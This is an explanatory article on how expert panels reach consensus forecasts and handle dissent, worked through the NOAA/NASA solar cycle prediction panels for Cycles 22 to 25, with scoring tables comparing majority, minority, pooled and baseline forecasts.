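# Consensus and Dissent in Expert Panel Forecasts: Solar Cycles, Interest Rates, Earthquakes and AI Risk

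## How panel forecasts are made and how they can be scored

To make an expert panel forecast, an agency, central bank or research body brings specialists together and asks them to settle on an answer. Such panels forecast the size of the next solar cycle, the path of inflation and interest rates, and the chance of a large earthquake. More recently, they have begun to estimate the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The specialists usually disagree, but the public mostly receives only the consensus forecast, a single figure with a margin of error. The panel issues this forecast in its own name whether or not every member believes it.

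A panel that publishes one number can hide disagreement among its experts. Whether this has mattered to the people relying on the number can't yet be judged for most AI forecasts, because the events lie in the future, but many older forecasts have come due. In 2019 the international Solar Cycle 25 Prediction Panel predicted a peak sunspot number of 115, give or take 10. The peak came in October 2024, at 161, according to *Solar Cycle 25 reached its maximum in October 2024*, from the Solar Influences Data Analysis Center (SIDC) in Brussels, which keeps the official sunspot count. The panel's slides show that its members had considered about 61 forecasts, with values from roughly 30 to 250. A satellite operator who read only the official figure would not have seen that spread.

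### From a call for forecasts to a statement

Solar physicists have documented the procedure well. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and NASA have convened a panel for every solar cycle since Cycle 22, in 1989. The process starts with an open call for predictions. In December 2018 the chairs of the Cycle 25 panel, Biesecker and Upton (2018), asked solar physicists to submit predictions by 1 February, each with a detailed account of its method. The panel also searched the published literature, released a preliminary forecast in April 2019 and announced the final one that December.

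A panel discards a lot between calling for forecasts and announcing a consensus. In *Solar Cycle 23 Project*, Joselyn, Anderson and colleagues (1996) describe how their panel of 12 scientists gathered 28 forecasts, converted those based on radio measurements into equivalent sunspot numbers, and sorted them all into six classes by technique. The panel chose one representative value for each class. These values ran from 115, the average of past cycles, to 200, which came from a rule of thumb that odd-numbered cycles are larger than the even-numbered ones before them. The panel gave most weight to methods based on early magnetic signs of the coming cycle, because those had done best in the past, and arrived at what it called a "reasoned consensus" of 160, with a range of 130 to 190. The lowest and highest class values both fell outside that range, but the panel printed all six beside the consensus,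 so readers could see what it had set aside.

Panels may finish by agreeing or by voting. The Cycle 23 panel was unanimous, according to the Space.com article *Solar Opposites*. Biesecker's *The Solar Cycle 24 Consensus Prediction* reports that the Cycle 24 panel split six to five and published both answers. Biesecker, who chaired that panel, had told Space.com that the aim was a "single, clear voice for the user community". Satellite operators need a figure to design around because they plan launches years ahead, and an active Sun expands the upper atmosphere, which increases drag on low satellites. A panel can give them that figure and still publish its disagreements below it.

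Panels also differ in whether they revisit their forecasts. The Cycle 23 panel met again in 1997 and 1998 to reconsider its forecast, according to the European Space Agency. The 2019 panel made no provision for updates, according to *Solar Cycle Progression Updated Prediction (Experimental)* (Miesch, 2024). NOAA began issuing its own monthly revisions in October 2023, after solar activity had clearly exceeded the panel's forecast.

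### Three things that people call dissent

A minority view is a forecast that fewer than half of a panel's members hold and that an observer could have identified before the outcome was known. The obvious solar example is the forecast of the five Cycle 24 panellists who voted for the larger cycle. Their disagreement is informative because they had looked at the same material as the other six, heard the arguments, and still reached a different conclusion.

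The spread of submissions is the range of the forecasts a panel receives, such as the 61 for Cycle 25. A wide spread suggests that the field is unsettled. It is not evidence that any panel member thought a peak sunspot number of 30 or 250 was likely, and many submissions come from methods with a poor track record or none.

Outside dissent is a rival forecast from people who are not on the panel. It can have a similar central value to the panel's forecast but a different margin of error. Pesnell sat on the Cycle 24 panel but not the Cycle 25 panel. In *Lessons learned from predictions of Solar Cycle 24* (2020), he used the Sun's magnetic field to calculate a peak of 125 ± 40 for Cycle 25. His central value is close to the panel's 115, but his margin is four times as wide and includes the eventual peak of 161. Outside forecasters are numerous, though, and have not had to answer the panel's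 objections. Karak (2026), in *Solar Cycle Prediction*, counted more than 130 predictions for Cycle 25.

### Why a dissenter chosen afterwards proves nothing

Pesnell found at least 105 predictions for Solar Cycle 24, which together covered every level of activity in the historical record. With that many forecasts, one will be right whatever the Sun does, so a single accurate forecast is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill.

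Pesnell's own table for Cycle 25 lists six figures, from 115 to 180, each based on a different assumption. The closest to the outcome is 150, which he derived from the number of days without sunspots around the minimum. But the correlation behind that figure was weak (r = −0.37), and in his conclusions Pesnell relied on the magnetic field, which pointed to a cycle only slightly stronger than the last. Crediting him with a forecast of 150 would therefore mean choosing the figure for him in hindsight.

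Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes can make a poor forecaster look better than a good one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. Another, the "extremist", had the same knowledge but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the good forecaster's was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Panels attract most attention when they miss badly, which is when someone who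 habitually makes extreme forecasts looks skilled.

A dissenting forecast counts as evidence only if someone recorded its predicted value and margin of error before the outcome, and only if the scorer also counts the times the same dissenter was wrong. Even then, the samples are small. Official solar panels, for example, have produced four forecasts since 1989.

### Scoring one invented forecast

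Suppose a panel of ten forecasts the peak of a solar cycle. Six members expect 100 and four expect 160. Each gives a margin of 10 either way, meaning a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, or about a 68% chance that the peak falls within that margin. Past peaks average 130, with a standard deviation of 40. The peak turns out to be 155.

The panel can summarise its members' forecasts in several ways. The median, the middle value when the forecasts are ranked, is 100, the same as the majority's forecast. The mean is 124, which no member predicted. The pooled distribution is a weighted average of the ten members' probability curves. It has a peak at 100 holding 60% of the probability, a peak at 160 holding 40%, and almost nothing between them. The historical baseline, which forecasts that the next case will equal the long-run average, does not require a panel.

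| Forecast | 68% range | Absolute error | Outcome in range? | Log score at 155 | Log score had the peak been 100 | Log score had it been 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (majority), 100 ± 10 | 90–110 | 55 | no | −18.3 | −3.2 | −7.7 |
| Mean, 124 ± 10 | 114–134 | 31 | no | −8.0 | −6.1 | −3.4 |
| Minority, 160 ± 10 | 150–170 | 5 | yes | −3.3 | −21.2 | −7.7 |
| Pooled distribution | 94–163 | 31 (from its mean) | yes | −4.3 | −3.7 | −7.7 |
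| Historical baseline, 130 ± 40 | 90–170 | 25 | yes | −4.8 | −4.9 | −4.6 |

Absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome. It is easy to read, but it ignores the margin. Lerch and colleagues note that absolute error is the right measure for a forecaster reporting a median, and squared error for one reporting a mean, so a panel should make clear which of the two it has published.

Coverage is how often outcomes fall inside the stated ranges. A single case is weak evidence, but over many cases about 68% of outcomes should fall inside 68% ranges. Coverage alone favours wide ranges, since a wide enough range contains every outcome.

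The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a forecast gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, except in Lerch and colleagues' version, which reverses the sign. The score combines accuracy and confidence in one figure. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists it among the strictly proper rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends including it in every evaluation because it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score, a popular alternative, gives better scores to outcomes near the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave them little probability. For the pooled distribution above, it would give a better score for an outcome of 130, in the empty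 gap, than for 160, although the pool makes 160 about 36 times as likely.

The log score's drawback is that it penalizes misses so severely that one can dominate a long average. The majority forecast's density at 155 was less than a millionth of the pool's. Much of the resulting penalty comes from the assumed bell curve. The Cycle 25 panel's slides give 115 ± 10 without attaching a probability to the margin, so a scorer has to choose one.

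In the table, a panel that publishes the pool scores half a point worse than one that publishes the majority view if the majority is right, and 14 points better if the minority is right. If the truth lies between the camps, the pool does badly and the plain mean does best. The choice therefore depends on why the members disagree. The pool is better when two camps hold rival theories, of which at most one is correct, and an average is better when members are making noisy estimates of the same thing.

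Statisticians are divided on this too. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that if every member's stated uncertainty is realistic, the pool is underconfident, and that this underconfidence grows as the members disagree more. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports studies that favour averaging the members' quantiles. For bell curves, this always gives a single peak, like the 124 ± 10 in the table. By contrast, *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for combining expert judgements, recommends first checking how far the experts' beliefs overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, because when the overlap is near 0 even the pool may obscure a disagreement that should be reported separately. The overlap between the two invented camps is about 0.01.

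### The sunspot number and its two scales

Sunspots are dark patches where strong magnetic fields break through the Sun's surface. Their number rises and falls in cycles. *Solar cycle prediction* (Petrovay, 2019) reports that these cycles average 11.0 years from minimum to minimum, though single cycles have lasted from 9.0 to 13.6 years. Observers count ten for every group of spots plus one for every spot, and correct for their instruments. Monthly figures fluctuate, so astronomers use a 13-month running average, the smoothed sunspot number, in which the first and last months count half. The highest smoothed number in a cycle measures the cycle's size. Because the average needs six months of data on either side, nobody can identify a peak until at least half a year after it.

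On 1 July 2015 SIDC replaced the whole sunspot number series. SIDC's *Sunspot Number Version 2.0* explains that the new scale drops a factor of 0.6 that dated from the nineteenth century and corrects several drifts in the old counts. Together these changes raise values after 1947 by about 45%, but the increase varies from cycle to cycle, as a comparison of the Version 1 peaks in SPENVIS's *Minima and maxima of sunspot number cycles* with SIDC's current list shows.

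| Cycle | Peak, Version 1 | Peak, Version 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64.2 | 107.1 | 1.67 |
| 19 | 201.3 | 285.0 | 1.42 |
| 22 | 158.5 | 212.5 | 1.34 |
| 23 | 120.8 | 180.3 | 1.49 |

Revising the sunspot number scale can even change the date of a cycle's peak. Solar Cycle 23 peaked in April 2000 on the old scale and in November 2001 on the new one.

A forecast and its outcome must therefore be on the same sunspot-number scale to be compared. For Cycles 22 to 24, whose panels forecast in Version 1 and whose peaks came before the change, it is safest to score in Version 1 and avoid conversion. Cycle 25 has to be scored in Version 2. Pesnell gives the average peak as 115 ± 40 on the old scale and 180 ± 60 on the new, so a forecast of 115 means an ordinary cycle in Version 1 and a weak one in Version 2. About half of the forecasts that reached the Cycle 25 panel were on the old scale.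 The panel's own forecast of 115 was on the new one, yet NOAA's *Solar Cycle 25 Forecast Update* (2019) described the coming cycle as "average in intensity".

### Polar magnetic fields as a predictor

Every solar cycle panel has considered forecasts based on the strength of the Sun's polar magnetic field around solar minimum, when the Sun's large-scale field is concentrated near its poles. Because the Sun's equator rotates faster than its higher latitudes, its rotation stretches the field lines around the Sun and strengthens them until loops of field rise through the surface and form sunspots. A strong polar field at minimum should therefore lead to a large cycle a few years later. As the spots decay, surface flows carry their remains towards the poles, where they cancel the old field and build the next one with the opposite polarity.

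The Wilcox Solar Observatory in California has measured the polar field regularly since 1976, so Petrovay has four complete pairs of polar field and following peak, for Cycles 21 to 24. The field before Cycle 24 was about half as strong as before Cycle 23, and the peak sunspot number fell from 180 to 116 (Version 2). A proportional fit to the four pairs has a typical scatter of about 25, which is good by the standards of solar cycle forecasting, though four points are very few. Pesnell found that polar-field forecasts were the only category with clearly positive skill for Cycle 24. Solar Cycle Science, a forecasting website, applied the same proportion to the field at the December 2019 minimum and got 120 for Cycle 25, about 40 below the actual peak.

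Writing after that miss, Karak still regards the polar field as the predictor with the best physical support, but warns that it may mislead if used well before the minimum. Petrovay puts the remaining warning time at three to four years. Space missions can last two full cycles, and their planners keep asking for earlier forecasts.

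## The first official solar forecasts: Cycles 22 and 23

The first two official solar panels both forecast a larger cycle than occurred. In 1989 a panel expected Cycle 22 to peak at a sunspot number of about 200, and the peak was 159. In 1996 another expected 160 for Cycle 23, which reached 121. All these figures are on the Version 1 scale. When forecasters revised the 1989 figure in 1990, a minority dissented and turned out to be right. The 1996 panel was unanimous.

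Sources differ on whether the 1989 panel counts as the first. Biesecker, in *Solar Cycle 24 Prediction Panel Update*, calls its forecast the first "official" one and the 1996 panel's the second. Pesnell thinks Cycle 23 was probably the first to get a consensus forecast from an official panel. The most likely reason for the difference is that the 1996 panel is better documented. It published its methods, its reasoning and the names of its members, while Biesecker's account of the 1989 forecast and its revision takes up two slides. Leaving out the 1989 panel would remove one of the few recorded minority views on solar cycles.

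### Cycle 22 and the Hubble telescope

Before 1989, solar forecasters compared their work at conferences. Biesecker counts 38 forecasts of Cycle 21 at a 1979 workshop in Boulder and 46 forecasts of Cycle 22 at a 1984 workshop in Meudon, near Paris.

The 1989 panel forecast a peak of about 200, roughly equal to the highest on record, the 201 of Cycle 19 in 1958. NOAA staff similarly wrote in *Predicted solar flare activity for the 1990s* that the cycle "may prove to be the highest ever", with a maximum in the first quarter of 1990.

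Biesecker attributes the figure of 200 to precursor methods, which estimate a cycle's size from signs that appear before it begins, and to the steep rise of Cycle 22 up to that point. The steep rise probably accounts for most of the overestimate. Roberts (1988), in *Sunspots are on the rise*, describes a forecast by Heckman, later a member of the 1996 panel, that relied entirely on the tendency of fast-growing cycles to peak higher. Roberts adds that the precursor method did not predict a record. Kane (1992), in *Did predictions of the maximum sunspot number for solar cycle No. 22 come true?*, reviews several forecasts based on geomagnetic activity (disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field), including 96 ± 20, 133, 144 ± 20, 164 ± 40 and 165 ± 35, all with central values well below 200. In 1997 Richard Thompson, an Australian forecaster on the Cycle 23 panel, used historical data to show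 his colleagues that a cycle's early rise is a poor guide to its final size.

The forecasters reconsidered in April 1990 because the space shuttle was about to release the Hubble Space Telescope, and a very active Sun would increase the drag on the telescope. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the shuttle would climb to a record 330 nautical miles, high enough for the $2 billion telescope to operate safely until a reboost in about 1995. The revised consensus was a peak of about 170, but a minority thought the maximum had already passed.

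The minority was right that the maximum had already passed. Joselyn and colleagues put the peak at 159 in July 1989, nine months before the April 1990 update. SIDC's *Cycles durations* dates it to November 1989 on the Version 2 scale, which is still before the update. The original forecast missed by 41 and the revised consensus by 11. Biesecker's slides contain no figure for the minority, but if the maximum was over, the smoothed series already showed the peak, so the implied error is close to zero. He gives no margins for either view, so a log score can't be calculated.

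The minority's task was easier than forecasting a cycle from scratch. The smoothed number runs six months behind, so the March 1990 count gave smoothed values only up to September 1989. Forecasters could see a high point in July and only two later values. For the consensus of 170 to be right, the smoothed number had to start climbing again and gain another 11 points. Cycles do sometimes climb to a second peak, as Cycle 23 later did, so the answer was not obvious. Biesecker does not record how many people held the minority view or why, so it is unclear whether they had a better argument or simply read the recent data more literally.

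The danger continued after the maximum. The cycle's most outstanding flare activity came in June 1991, almost two years after the peak, according to Space Weather Services, the Australian forecasting centre. Hubble sank slowly. NASA gives its altitude as 331.6 nautical miles at release and 316.8 when astronauts returned in December 1993, a loss of about 15 in 44 months. It lost another 1.4 nautical miles over the next 38 months, as the Sun quietened.

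### The six methods before the Cycle 23 panel

The panel that met in Boulder in September 1996 left a much fuller record. Joselyn and colleagues give a low, central and high value for each of their six classes of forecast. The table below scores these forecasts against the Version 1 peak of 120.8. The log scores are based on the assumption that each range is a 68% range on a bell curve, which the panel did not state.

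| Method | Forecast | Range | Error | Outcome in range? | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even/odd rule | 200 | 165–235 | +79 | no | −7.0 |
| Precursor | 160 | 140–180 | +39 | no | −5.8 |
| Spectral analysis | 155 | 135–185 | +34 | no | −5.1 |
| Recent climatology (Cycle 18 onwards) | 155 | 125–185 | +34 | no | −5.0 |
| Neural networks | 140 | 110–170 | +19 | yes | −4.5 |
| Climatology (all cycles) | 115 | 75–155 | −6 | yes | −4.6 |
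| **Consensus** | **160** | **130–190** | **+39** | **no** | **−5.2** |

Climatology, the average of past cycles, was the simplest method and came closest. Neural networks did a tenth of a point better on the log score because their range was narrower. The consensus had the same central value as the precursor methods but scored better because the panel widened the margin from 20 to 30. The panel may have meant that margin as more than a 68% range. Three of its members called 130 and 190 "extremes" on the website of the European Space Agency (ESA). If they meant a 95% range, the consensus scores about −7, as badly as the even/odd rule.

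The panel was right to reject the even/odd rule, which had the most impressive run of successes. *An Early Estimate for the Size of Cycle 23* lists six consecutive pairs, from Cycles 10 and 11 to Cycles 20 and 21, in which the odd-numbered cycle was larger, by 40 on average. Adding 40 to Cycle 22's 159 gives a forecast of about 200. Joselyn and colleagues objected that conditions on the Sun and around the Earth did not resemble those before Cycle 19, the last cycle of that size. Cycle 23 peaked 38 below Cycle 22.

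The panel did well on timing when judged by the old sunspot scale. In 1996 it forecast a peak in March 2000, and it later moved the date to April 2000, the month the smoothed sunspot number peaked on that scale. On the Version 2 scale, the peak came in November 2001, outside even the widest range the panel gave, January 1999 to June 2001.

### Why the panel trusted precursors

Precursor methods assume that a solar cycle begins before its first sunspots appear. While the old cycle is fading, fast streams of solar wind flow out of coronal holes, regions where the Sun's magnetic field opens into space. As the Sun rotates, these streams repeatedly sweep past the Earth and disturb its magnetic field. A continuous index of these disturbances goes back to 1868, far longer than direct measurements of the Sun's polar field. Joselyn and colleagues argued that the disturbances are physically linked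 to the polar field, so geomagnetic records can stand in for the missing polar measurements.

Thompson, for example, found that the number of disturbed days during a cycle depends equally on the sizes of that cycle and the next. Once a cycle is over, a forecaster can count its disturbed days, use past data to estimate the sum of the two peaks, and subtract the known peak to forecast the next one.

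Biesecker's *Solar Maximum…We Hardly Knew Ye* reproduces a table of the errors of nine methods over five cycles, by David Hathaway, a NASA solar physicist who sat on the 1996 panel. A minus sign means the forecast was too low. The typical error is the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses. It is calculated only from Cycles 19 to 22, whose outcomes the panel knew.

| Method | Cycle 19 | Cycle 20 | Cycle 21 | Cycle 22 | Typical error, 19–22 | Cycle 23 |
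|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of past cycles | −94.8 | −9.1 | −53.5 | −48.6 | 60 | −10.1 |
| Long-term trend | −91.6 | 8.7 | −36.2 | −25.3 | 51 | 17.8 |
| Gleissberg cycle | −80.4 | 18.5 | −51.6 | −51.1 | 55 | −9.6 |
| Even/odd rule | −59.3 | – | −22.3 | – | 45 | 61.1 |
| Amplitude and period | −74.1 | 0.3 | −61.2 | −25.3 | 50 | 9.7 |
| Maximum and minimum | −83.9 | 21.6 | −22.9 | −15.0 | 45 | 1.8 |
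| Ohl (geomagnetic) | −55.4 | 19.1 | 21.8 | 4.4 | 31 | 22.2 |
| Feynman (geomagnetic) | −42.8 | 9.6 | 26.9 | 3.6 | 26 | 41.1 |
| Thompson (geomagnetic) | −17.8 | 8.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | 18 | 40.1 |

The panel's choice was sound on this record. All three geomagnetic methods had been more accurate than every other method, and the mean of past cycles had the largest typical error of the nine methods. The ranking nearly reversed in Cycle 23. The four best forecasts came from methods that ignore geomagnetic activity, and Thompson's method, the most accurate until then, missed by 40.

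The earlier record is weaker than it looks, and even its genuine successes cover only four cycles. Thompson published his method in 1993, so its errors for Cycles 19 to 22 were calculated after the peaks were known. Some formulas will fit so few cycles by chance, and those are the ones that get into tables.

Outside forecasters shared the panel's confidence. *Solar Cycle 23 forecast update* (1998) opens by saying that long-range solar activity "has succumbed to scientific methods". It used solar, interplanetary and geomagnetic precursors to forecast 153 ± 30. Even the bottom of that range, 123, was slightly too high.

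Pesnell attributes some of the overestimate to the long decay of Cycle 23, but that decay came years after the 1996 forecast and could only have distorted forecasts of Cycle 24. His more general point does apply to the 1996 forecast. Many geomagnetic methods first subtract the disturbance caused by the current cycle, so any error in the subtraction carries over into the forecast.

### Could anyone have known?

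Nobody choosing a method by its track record in 1996 would have picked the long-run average. Its success also owed a good deal to luck, because with a standard deviation of 40, a forecast of 115 has about a 12% chance of landing within 6 points of the outcome.

When the panel reconvened in 1997, it reviewed ten new forecasts and two updated ones. It discounted those predicting an average or low cycle because each relied on the entire sunspot record, whereas the panel gave more weight to recent, highly active cycles and to precursors (Solar Cycle 23 Panel, 1997).

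This choice made a large difference to two forecasts presented at that meeting. Both used versions of a statistical technique that projects a new cycle from the shape of earlier ones, and both predicted the Sun's radio output, which rises and falls with the sunspot number. Jerry Owens of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center used Cycles 1 to 22 and got a median peak of 149 radio units, equivalent to a sunspot number of about 103. Alan Thomson of the British Geological Survey used only Cycles 18 to 22 and got 175.5 radio units, just inside the panel's range of 175 to 235. Owens's equivalent sunspot number was 18 below the eventual peak, less than half the panel's error.

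Owens was on the panel, so his figure is the nearest thing to a minority view in the Cycle 23 record. But nothing shows that he preferred it to 160, and the panel reported no disagreement. Biesecker later told SpaceNews that forecasters at the time tended to expect a big cycle, and "It was just a question of how big."

The argument for relying on recent cycles was reasonable but weak. Cycles 18 to 22 had an average peak of 157, compared with 120 for Cycles 10 to 22. But Cycle 20 had peaked at only 111, so an ordinary cycle would have had a recent precedent. The panel members writing for ESA acknowledged that activity would fall back, "as the historical records indicate that it must eventually". The agreement among methods also added less support than it seemed to. Joselyn and colleagues noted that four of the six classes of method broadly agreed, but recent climatology, spectral analysis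 and neural networks all extrapolate from past solar activity, so the same run of large cycles could raise all three forecasts.

Combining the six methods mechanically would hardly have helped. Their plain average is 154, and a pooled distribution with equal weights scores −5.1, compared with −5.2 for the consensus. Most of the methods were too high, and no weighting that respected the known record would have given climatology the most weight. The panel's margin of ±30 was also defensible. If it meant a 68% range, a miss as large as Cycle 23's should happen about one time in five. The panel kept its forecast of 160 at its third meeting, in October 1998, when it already had two years of data from the new cycle.

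The dispute over the central figure mattered little to some users. Marshall routinely told spacecraft designers to plan for the 95th percentile of its forecast, a sunspot number of about 180. That was within the panel's range and well above the cycle's actual peak. An engineer who followed this advice would have built in more protection than the cycle required, whether the forecast for the most likely peak was 103 or 160.

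## Solar Cycle 24: a panel that published its split

The Solar Cycle 24 panel could not agree on one forecast, so in April 2007 it published two. One predicted a peak sunspot number of 140 ± 20 in October 2011, and the other predicted 90 ± 10 in August 2012. Five members voted for the larger cycle and six for the smaller one. In May 2009 most of the panel settled on a peak of 90 in May 2013. The cycle peaked at 81.9 in April 2014. All sunspot numbers here are on the Version 1 scale.

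The majority was therefore right about the cycle's size, though one changed vote would have made the majority wrong. Of the four official solar panels, this one left the clearest record of disagreement, because both sides stated a number, a margin and a date before anyone knew the outcome.

### Twelve members and eleven votes

NOAA chaired the panel and NASA paid for it. Biesecker, the chair, lists twelve voting members from American, Australian, Belgian and Swedish institutions, two ex-officio members and eight consultants. Eleven of the twelve voted on the size of the cycle, and he does not explain the missing vote.

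Several members had already made their own forecasts. In *Predictions of Solar Cycle 24*, Pesnell (2007), who was also on the panel, compiled 45 forecasts to support its work. Thompson, the Australian forecaster from the 1996 panel, forecast 180 ± 32, and Hathaway and a colleague forecast 160 ± 25. Dikpati, who modelled the Sun's interior at a research centre in Boulder, forecast 155 to 180 with two co-authors, and a group that included the Belgian member, Van der Linden, forecast 152 to 197. Svalgaard and two colleagues forecast only 70 ± 2. The central values of all 45 forecasts ranged from 42 to 185, with a median of 115, the same as the average of past cycles.

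When the panel first met in October 2006, it leaned towards a strong cycle. Cycle 23 then took longer to fade than expected, and some members changed their minds. By 20 March 2007 the Solar Cycle 24 Prediction Panel (2007) had concluded that it could not settle enough questions to agree on a single figure, and that it would be able to answer them in the year after solar minimum. NOAA published anyway, because its customers had been asking for a forecast for more than a year.

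The panel's statement gives no count of the vote. NOAA's press release, *Next Solar Storm Cycle Will Start Late* (2007), describes the panel as "evenly split". Only Biesecker's slides for the workshop where NOAA announced the forecast show that the panel favored a small cycle by 6–5. They also give a second count of 5.8 to 5.2, in which members could divide their vote according to their confidence in each forecast.

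Both published figures were less extreme than the forecasts they were based on. The large-cycle figure of 140 was lower than all four high forecasts from members, and the small-cycle figure of 90 was higher than Svalgaard's forecast of 70. Even so, Biesecker told the workshop that the next cycle would be "neither extreme, nor average", and neither camp expected a peak near 115.

### One cycle of magnetic memory or several

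Everyone on the panel agreed that magnetic field near the Sun's poles is the raw material for later sunspots, but they disagreed about how long it continues to affect them. Gas at the Sun's surface drifts towards the poles, sinks, and returns towards the equator deep inside, in a circulation called the meridional flow. If this flow carries most of the magnetic field into the interior, the trip is slow, and fields from two or three cycles are in transit at once. If turbulence spreads the field downwards faster than the flow can carry it, only the most recent polar field matters. Biesecker, the panel's chair, summarised the dispute as whether the solar memory lasts 20 to 30 years or 11 years, and labelled the summary a personal view.

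The choice between a short and a long memory made a large difference for Cycle 24. With a short memory, the forecast depended on the polar field at the end of Cycle 23, which was about half as strong as one cycle earlier. With a long memory, the fields left by the two strong cycles before Cycle 23 also affected the forecast.

Forecasts from two computer models of the solar dynamo, the process that generates the Sun's magnetic field, showed how much depended on the length of the Sun's magnetic memory. Dikpati's model, with a long memory, gave a cycle 30–50% stronger than Cycle 23. A model by Choudhuri, Chatterjee and Jiang, with a short memory, gave a peak sunspot number of 80. *Exploring the Physical Basis of Solar Cycle Predictions* (2007) was the first paper to compare long and short memory within a single model. It appeared that September, five months after the panel published its vote.

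The large-cycle camp also argued from disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. *Solar Opposites* reported that Hathaway and Pesnell presented the two cases to a meeting of geophysicists in San Francisco in December 2006. Hathaway pointed out that geomagnetic disturbances had peaked strongly in 2003, and that strong peaks had preceded large cycles in the past. Pesnell pointed to the Sun's weak polar field, which suggested a small cycle. Both said their methods had agreed in the past. Geomagnetic methods had the better record at the time, but they had just overestimated Cycle 23.

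Later research has favoured the short memory. *Solar Cycle Propagation, Memory, and Prediction* (2013) uses about a century of indirect measurements and finds that the polar field at a minimum is significantly correlated with the size of the next cycle, but not with the sizes of the two cycles after that. *Does the mean-field alpha effect have any impact on the memory of the solar cycle?* (2020) revisits the models that had produced a long memory. It finds that the memory shrinks to one cycle when the model also includes the twisting of magnetic field by turbulent gas, provided the strength of that twisting does not fluctuate. Karak now considers it meaningless to predict a cycle before the previous one has reached its maximum. This evidence, which was not available to the eleven people who voted, matters more than the outcome of Cycle 24, because one cycle could have been small for many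 reasons.

### What would have changed their minds

Biesecker asked each camp what would make it concede. The small-cycle members said they would reconsider if the polar field or geomagnetic activity strengthened before March 2008, when the panel expected solar minimum. The large-cycle members would reconsider if the minimum dragged on beyond that date. In an update a year later, Biesecker listed three further conditions from them:

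- a clear demonstration of how polar fields could produce sunspots at low latitudes only a few years later
- a further halving of the meridional flow, which was already historically weak
- no sign of new-cycle sunspots by the middle of 2008

Few panels state such conditions, but these varied in quality. Observations could settle the date of the minimum, but showing how polar fields make sunspots is a research programme that no one was likely to finish in a year. The small-cycle camp also never said how much strengthening would be enough to change its forecast.

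The panel planned to review conditions every three months and expected to agree by about March 2008. It met that month and remained split. By then new-cycle spots had begun to appear at high latitudes, so the large-cycle camp had one less reason to concede. The smoothed sunspot number had dipped to 5.9 in September 2007 and risen to 6.0 in October, and Biesecker asked in his update whether the minimum had already passed. But the Sun grew quieter, and the minimum came in December 2008, nine months after the date the panel had forecast.

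That delay met the large-cycle camp's original condition. On 8 May 2009 the panel predicted a peak of 90 in May 2013, and NOAA (2009) attributed the agreement to the unusually long, deep lull. NOAA's *Solar Cycle 24 Prediction Updated May 2009* (2009) describes the prediction as "a consensus opinion, not a unanimous decision", backed by a supermajority. NOAA gave no vote count this time and no figure for the dissenters.

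At least one dissenter is known from the press. The Register's *Solar Cycle 24 set to be a quiet affair* (2009), relaying an article in New Scientist, names Dikpati as still expecting a cycle 30–50% stronger than Cycle 23. Cycle 24 was 32% weaker. She said that the Sun was in a quiet period and that once it took off "it could be a completely different story". Her reply shows how hard it is to hold a forecaster to conditions that a group has agreed on. Although the minimum had lasted well past March 2008, she could still reasonably say that the cycle had barely started.

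The panel was also more confident in the forecast that turned out worse. In 2007 it rated its confidence in the date of the minimum as "high" and in the two peaks as only "moderate". The date, which all members agreed on, was off by nine months, more than its stated margin of six. The actual peak fell within the range of one of the two forecasts that divided the panel. Waiting until 2009 did not refine the estimate of the cycle's size. The panel kept the small-cycle camp's 2007 figure and dropped the other one. Karak similarly finds that, in the wider literature, forecasts of Cycle 24 made in 2009 were no better than earlier ones.

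### The outcome

Biesecker scored the 2009 forecast himself. The peak of 81.9 was within the forecast's margin of 10, but it came eleven months later than predicted, outside the margin of six months. The dates predicted in 2007 were further off, August 2012 by 20 months and October 2011 by 30.

The peak came late because the Sun's two hemispheres were out of step. The northern hemisphere peaked in September 2011 and the southern in April 2014. The panel knew that the hemispheres could differ but had little data on this, and it forecast a single curve for the whole Sun. Even a perfect forecast of the cycle's size would not have given the right date. When Biesecker put the actual size, 81.9, into the standard curve for a solar cycle, it peaked in October 2013.

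The double peak also misled anyone who scored the forecasts early. The smoothed sunspot number reached 67 in February 2012 and then fell. Taking that as the provisional maximum, Biesecker (2013) asked who had been right and listed forecasts of 74, 70 and 70. After activity in the southern hemisphere rose and produced a higher second peak, three forecasts of exactly 80 were closer than any of them.

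In 2007, the panel's majority forecast a peak sunspot number of 90 and its minority forecast 140, both on the old sunspot scale. *Solar Cycle Update* (Biesecker, 2016) gives the actual peak as 81.9 on that scale, so the majority missed by 8 and the minority by 58. Today's official list uses a new scale, on which the peak was 116.4. Someone who compares the 2007 forecasts with that figure may wrongly conclude that the minority was slightly closer, missing by 24 rather than 26.

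### Scoring the split

The panel did not say how likely the peak was to fall within its margins of error, so the table below treats each margin as one standard deviation of a bell curve. The density is the forecast probability per unit of sunspot number near 81.9. The pooled distribution weights the small-cycle curve by 6/11 and the large-cycle curve by 5/11. The single bell curve has the same mean and variance as the pooled distribution but only one peak.

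| Forecast | Error | Density at 81.9 | Log score | Log score had the peak been 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (median), 90 ± 10 | 8 | 0.029 | −3.55 | −15.72 |
| Minority, 140 ± 20 | 58 | 0.0003 | −8.13 | −3.91 |
| Pooled distribution | 31 (from its mean) | 0.016 | −4.15 | −4.70 |
| Single bell curve, 113 ± 29 | 31 | 0.008 | −4.85 | −4.73 |
| Historical baseline, 115 ± 40 | 33 | 0.007 | −4.95 | −4.80 |

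The majority forecast did best because the majority was right. Publishing only that figure would have gained the panel 0.6 over the pool, but it would have lost 11 if the minority had been right.

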